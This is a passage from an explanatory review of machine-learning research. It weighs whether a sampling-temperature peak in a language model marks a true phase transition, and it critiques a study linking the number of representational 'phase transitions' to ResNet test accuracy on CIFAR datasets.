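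Another of their experiments shows how a simple control can test the claim of a phase transition. They varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a trained model's choice of words is, and found a peak in D where the text went from coherent to disordered. They found a similar peak in a basic model that picks each word by its overall frequency, regardless of the other words. In physics, phase transitions arise from interactions between many parts, and the words in this basic model don't interact. Arnold and colleagues therefore think the peak is better described as a crossover.

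### Do counted transitions predict accuracy?

If abrupt reorganisations matter for learning, their number in a run might predict how well the network performs. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) tested this in 75 fine-tuning runs of image-recognition networks with 18, 50 or 101 layers. Every 5 epochs, he measured class separability, the share of the variation in a network's activations that lies between classes of images rather than within them. He counted a phase transition whenever this share changed by more than 5% of its starting value in any of four blocks of layers.

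On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in 10 classes, networks with more transitions were less accurate (r = −0.84). The correlation was −0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It was weaker and not statistically significant on a harder dataset (−0.45) and on deliberately corrupted images (−0.19).

Most of the strong correlations come from differences between the three networks, as the CIFAR-10 averages suggest:

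| Network | Transitions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.7 | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.7 | 79.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.7 | 74.0% |

When Jithendrakumar compared only runs of the same network, the correlation between accuracy and the number of transitions was 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and −0.26 on CIFAR-100, and it wasn't significant on any dataset. A less strict analysis, which assumes that both change linearly with depth, still gives −0.69 on CIFAR-100 (p = 0.007). But that assumption fails there, because the average number of transitions was 0.8 with 18 layers and 7.8 with both 50 and 101 layers. These results give little evidence that the number of transitions predicts accuracy for a given network, although with 5 or 10 runs per network, the study could have missed a modest effect.

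The count is also a poor measure of abruptness. Measuring every 5 epochs in a 50-epoch run allows only about ten transitions, and ResNet-101 averaged nearly nine. A steady rise of 6% of the starting value between measurements would count as a transition every time, while one jump of 50% would count once. A high count is therefore more likely to indicate continuous drift than repeated jumps.

The result may also depend on the 5% threshold. Jithendrakumar argues that any other threshold would lead to the same conclusion if it ranked the runs in the same order, but he didn't save the separability series needed to check the order. With a threshold of 10%, networks that drifted steadily could have had no transitions, and the ranking might have reversed.
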